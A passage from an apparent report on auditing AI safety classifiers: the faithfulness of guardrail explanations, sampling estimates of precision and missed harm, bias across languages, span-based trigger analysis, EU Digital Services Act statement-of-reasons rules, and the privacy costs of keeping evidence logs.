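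Another guardrail gives its verdict without writing any reasoning and reconstructs the reasoning on demand. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports similarity scores of 0.83 to 0.89 between these reconstructions and the reasoning of ARBITER, the guardrail's teacher model. The scores measure resemblance to ARBITER's reasoning, which may not be how the guardrail reached its verdict. Wu and colleagues' evidence scores of 12% to 15% for the best explaining guardrail don't show how a verdict was reached either, because they measure wording shared with reference quotations.

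### Auditing with verdicts

Auditors usually care more about patterns across thousands of decisions than about any single one. A log of verdicts without marked spans is still useful for finding these patterns if it also records the time, score, threshold, action taken, and model and policy versions. If flags rise from 1.1% to 2% of messages on the day of a model update, the update is the obvious first thing to check.

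Flag rates don't show how many flags are wrong, so someone has to read a sample. In the earlier example of one million requests, the classifier raised 10,890 flags, of which 900 were correct. Suppose an auditor draws 400 flags at random and reviewers find that 33 are correct. Estimated precision is 33/400, or 8.25%, and the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.0825 × 0.9175 / 400) = 2.7 percentage points

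Precision is therefore probably between 5.6% and 10.9%. One day of reading is enough to show that most flags are false.

Missed harm is much harder to measure. The classifier missed 100 harmful messages among the 989,110 it didn't flag, or about one in 9,900. A random sample of 400 of these would contain no harmful messages 96% of the time. Even then, the true rate could be as high as about three divided by the sample size, or 0.75%, which would mean more than 7,400 missed messages. The auditor would need to sample about 99,000 messages to expect to find ten harmful ones, and reviewing them at thirty seconds each would take over 800 hours.

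Scores make the search for misses more efficient. Suppose 10,000 unflagged messages scored just below the threshold and 80 of the 100 misses are among them. A sample of 1,000 from that group should contain about eight misses, and multiplying by ten gives a good estimate of the group's total. The auditor still needs to sample the low-scoring messages, because any harmful message that the classifier scored as harmless will be among them.

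Auditors also need reviewed samples to compare error rates between groups. Suppose 100,000 customers write in English and 100,000 in Portuguese, each sending one message, and the classifier flags 1,000 of the English messages and 2,000 of the Portuguese ones. The Portuguese messages might contain more violations. But if reviewers find that 180 of 200 sampled English flags and 190 of 200 sampled Portuguese flags are false, the estimated totals are 900 and 1,900 false flags, so harmless Portuguese messages are about twice as likely to be flagged. An overall average would not show this difference. In Mathew and colleagues' bias tests, the best model's combined score was about 0.8, but its score on posts mentioning Asian people was about 0.7.

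### What spans add to an audit

Spans can help an auditor find the cause of the errors. Of the 400 sampled flags, 367 were false. If 110 of the false flags have a marked phrase containing "landlord", about 30% of all the false flags, or roughly 3,000, may have the same trigger. Many could come from messages in which tenants ask whether their rent has reached the landlord.

An auditor could find some of this without spans by counting words in the stored messages. Islam and Surdeanu use a count of this kind when they train LEG. For a word that appears in s safe contexts and u unsafe ones, they compute approximately

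|s − u| / (s + u)

An auditor could score each word in the reviewed flags by subtracting the number of correct flags it appears in from the number of false ones, then dividing by the sum of the two. If "landlord" appeared in 90 false flags and 10 correct ones, its score would be 0.8, which suggests that the word usually accompanies a mistake. This method works less well for phrases, because their wording varies, and it can pick out words that only appear near the real trigger.

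Spans can mislead in the same way if they aren't faithful, so the auditor should run a deletion test on the suspected trigger. In the 110 messages, the auditor could replace "my landlord" with "my bank" wherever the sentence still makes sense. If most of the flags disappear, "landlord" is a real trigger, and new training examples may fix the problem. If the flags remain, the highlights pointed to the wrong cause. The test requires the original messages and the exact version of the classifier that judged them.

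Labelled spans also let an auditor compare a decision with the policy. If the bank's rule bans requests for another customer's data without permission, the auditor can see that the detector found a request and another customer but didn't check for permission. A verdict of "unsafe: privacy" could have been based on any of several rules. In an appeal, Dana Reyes can send the landlord's written consent as evidence of permission.

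### Statements of reasons in EU law

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to send a user a statement of reasons when it restricts their content or account because the content is illegal or breaks the service's terms. The statement must describe the restriction, the facts the service relied on, any use of automation, and how to challenge the decision. It must also name the law or term in question and explain why the content breaks it.

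The law requires this information to be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible" in the circumstances, and to let the user challenge the decision effectively. Article 17 doesn't require marked spans, but quoting a phrase and the rule it breaks would supply much of the explanation, which a category alone would leave out. Because the statement must give the facts the service relied on, an explanation that is merely plausible could misinform the user.

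Under Article 24, online platforms other than small ones must also send their statements to a public Transparency Database. *The DSA's Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023) analysed 353 million records that eight large social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. The paper found that platforms only partly followed the database's intended structure and that many records were inconsistent, especially those from X. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) studied 131 million statements from November 2023 and concluded that the database's design left platforms a lot of discretion over how much to disclose.

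Neither result shows exactly what users were told, because the notice to a user can contain more than the public record. Article 24 bans personal data from the database, so a platform often couldn't publish the marked words even if it sent them to the user. Outside researchers also can't check a decision against the original post, which isn't in the database.

Whether the duty applies to chatbots depends on what the service does. Article 3 defines hosting as storing information that a user provides, at the user's request. A company that lets users publish their own chatbots or share conversations seems to fit that definition, and would owe a statement of reasons if it removed a chatbot or conversation for breaking its terms. The duty could also apply when a chatbot company stores users' conversations and suspends an account over their content. An ordinary refusal is harder to fit into Article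 17, which covers restrictions on information from the user, because the assistant is withholding its own response. On this reading, the bank would not owe Dana Reyes a statement of reasons under the Act for refusing to read out the balance.

### The cost of keeping the evidence

A log of spans gathers the most sensitive parts of many messages in one place. For a personal-data filter, it would be a list of names, account numbers and passwords. Someone who stole a log of full messages would have the same information but would have to search for it.

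Storing only labels and positions avoids this, but once the bank deletes the email, an entry such as "42–71, request for another person's data" doesn't show what the customer asked. Keeping a redacted copy can make the positions wrong, because placeholders change the length of the text. If the bank replaces the name and account number with [PRIVATE_PERSON] and [ACCOUNT_NUMBER], the request moves to 55–84, and the old positions select "BER]. Please read me my landl". A log that refers to a redacted copy therefore needs new positions for every span.

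A company can store a cryptographic fingerprint of the original email, which is a short code computed from the text. If the customer later produces the email, the company can confirm that it is the one the classifier judged. The fingerprint can't restore a deleted message, and someone could work out a short message by trying likely texts unless a secret key protects the fingerprint.

The company also has to keep enough text for appeals and audits. Article 20 of the Digital Services Act gives users of the larger online platforms at least six months to complain about a decision. If the company deleted flagged messages after a week, the people handling those complaints would have only a verdict or the start and end positions of a span, with no text to check them against. To measure missed harm, the company must also keep a random sample of unflagged messages, nearly all from customers who did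 nothing wrong.
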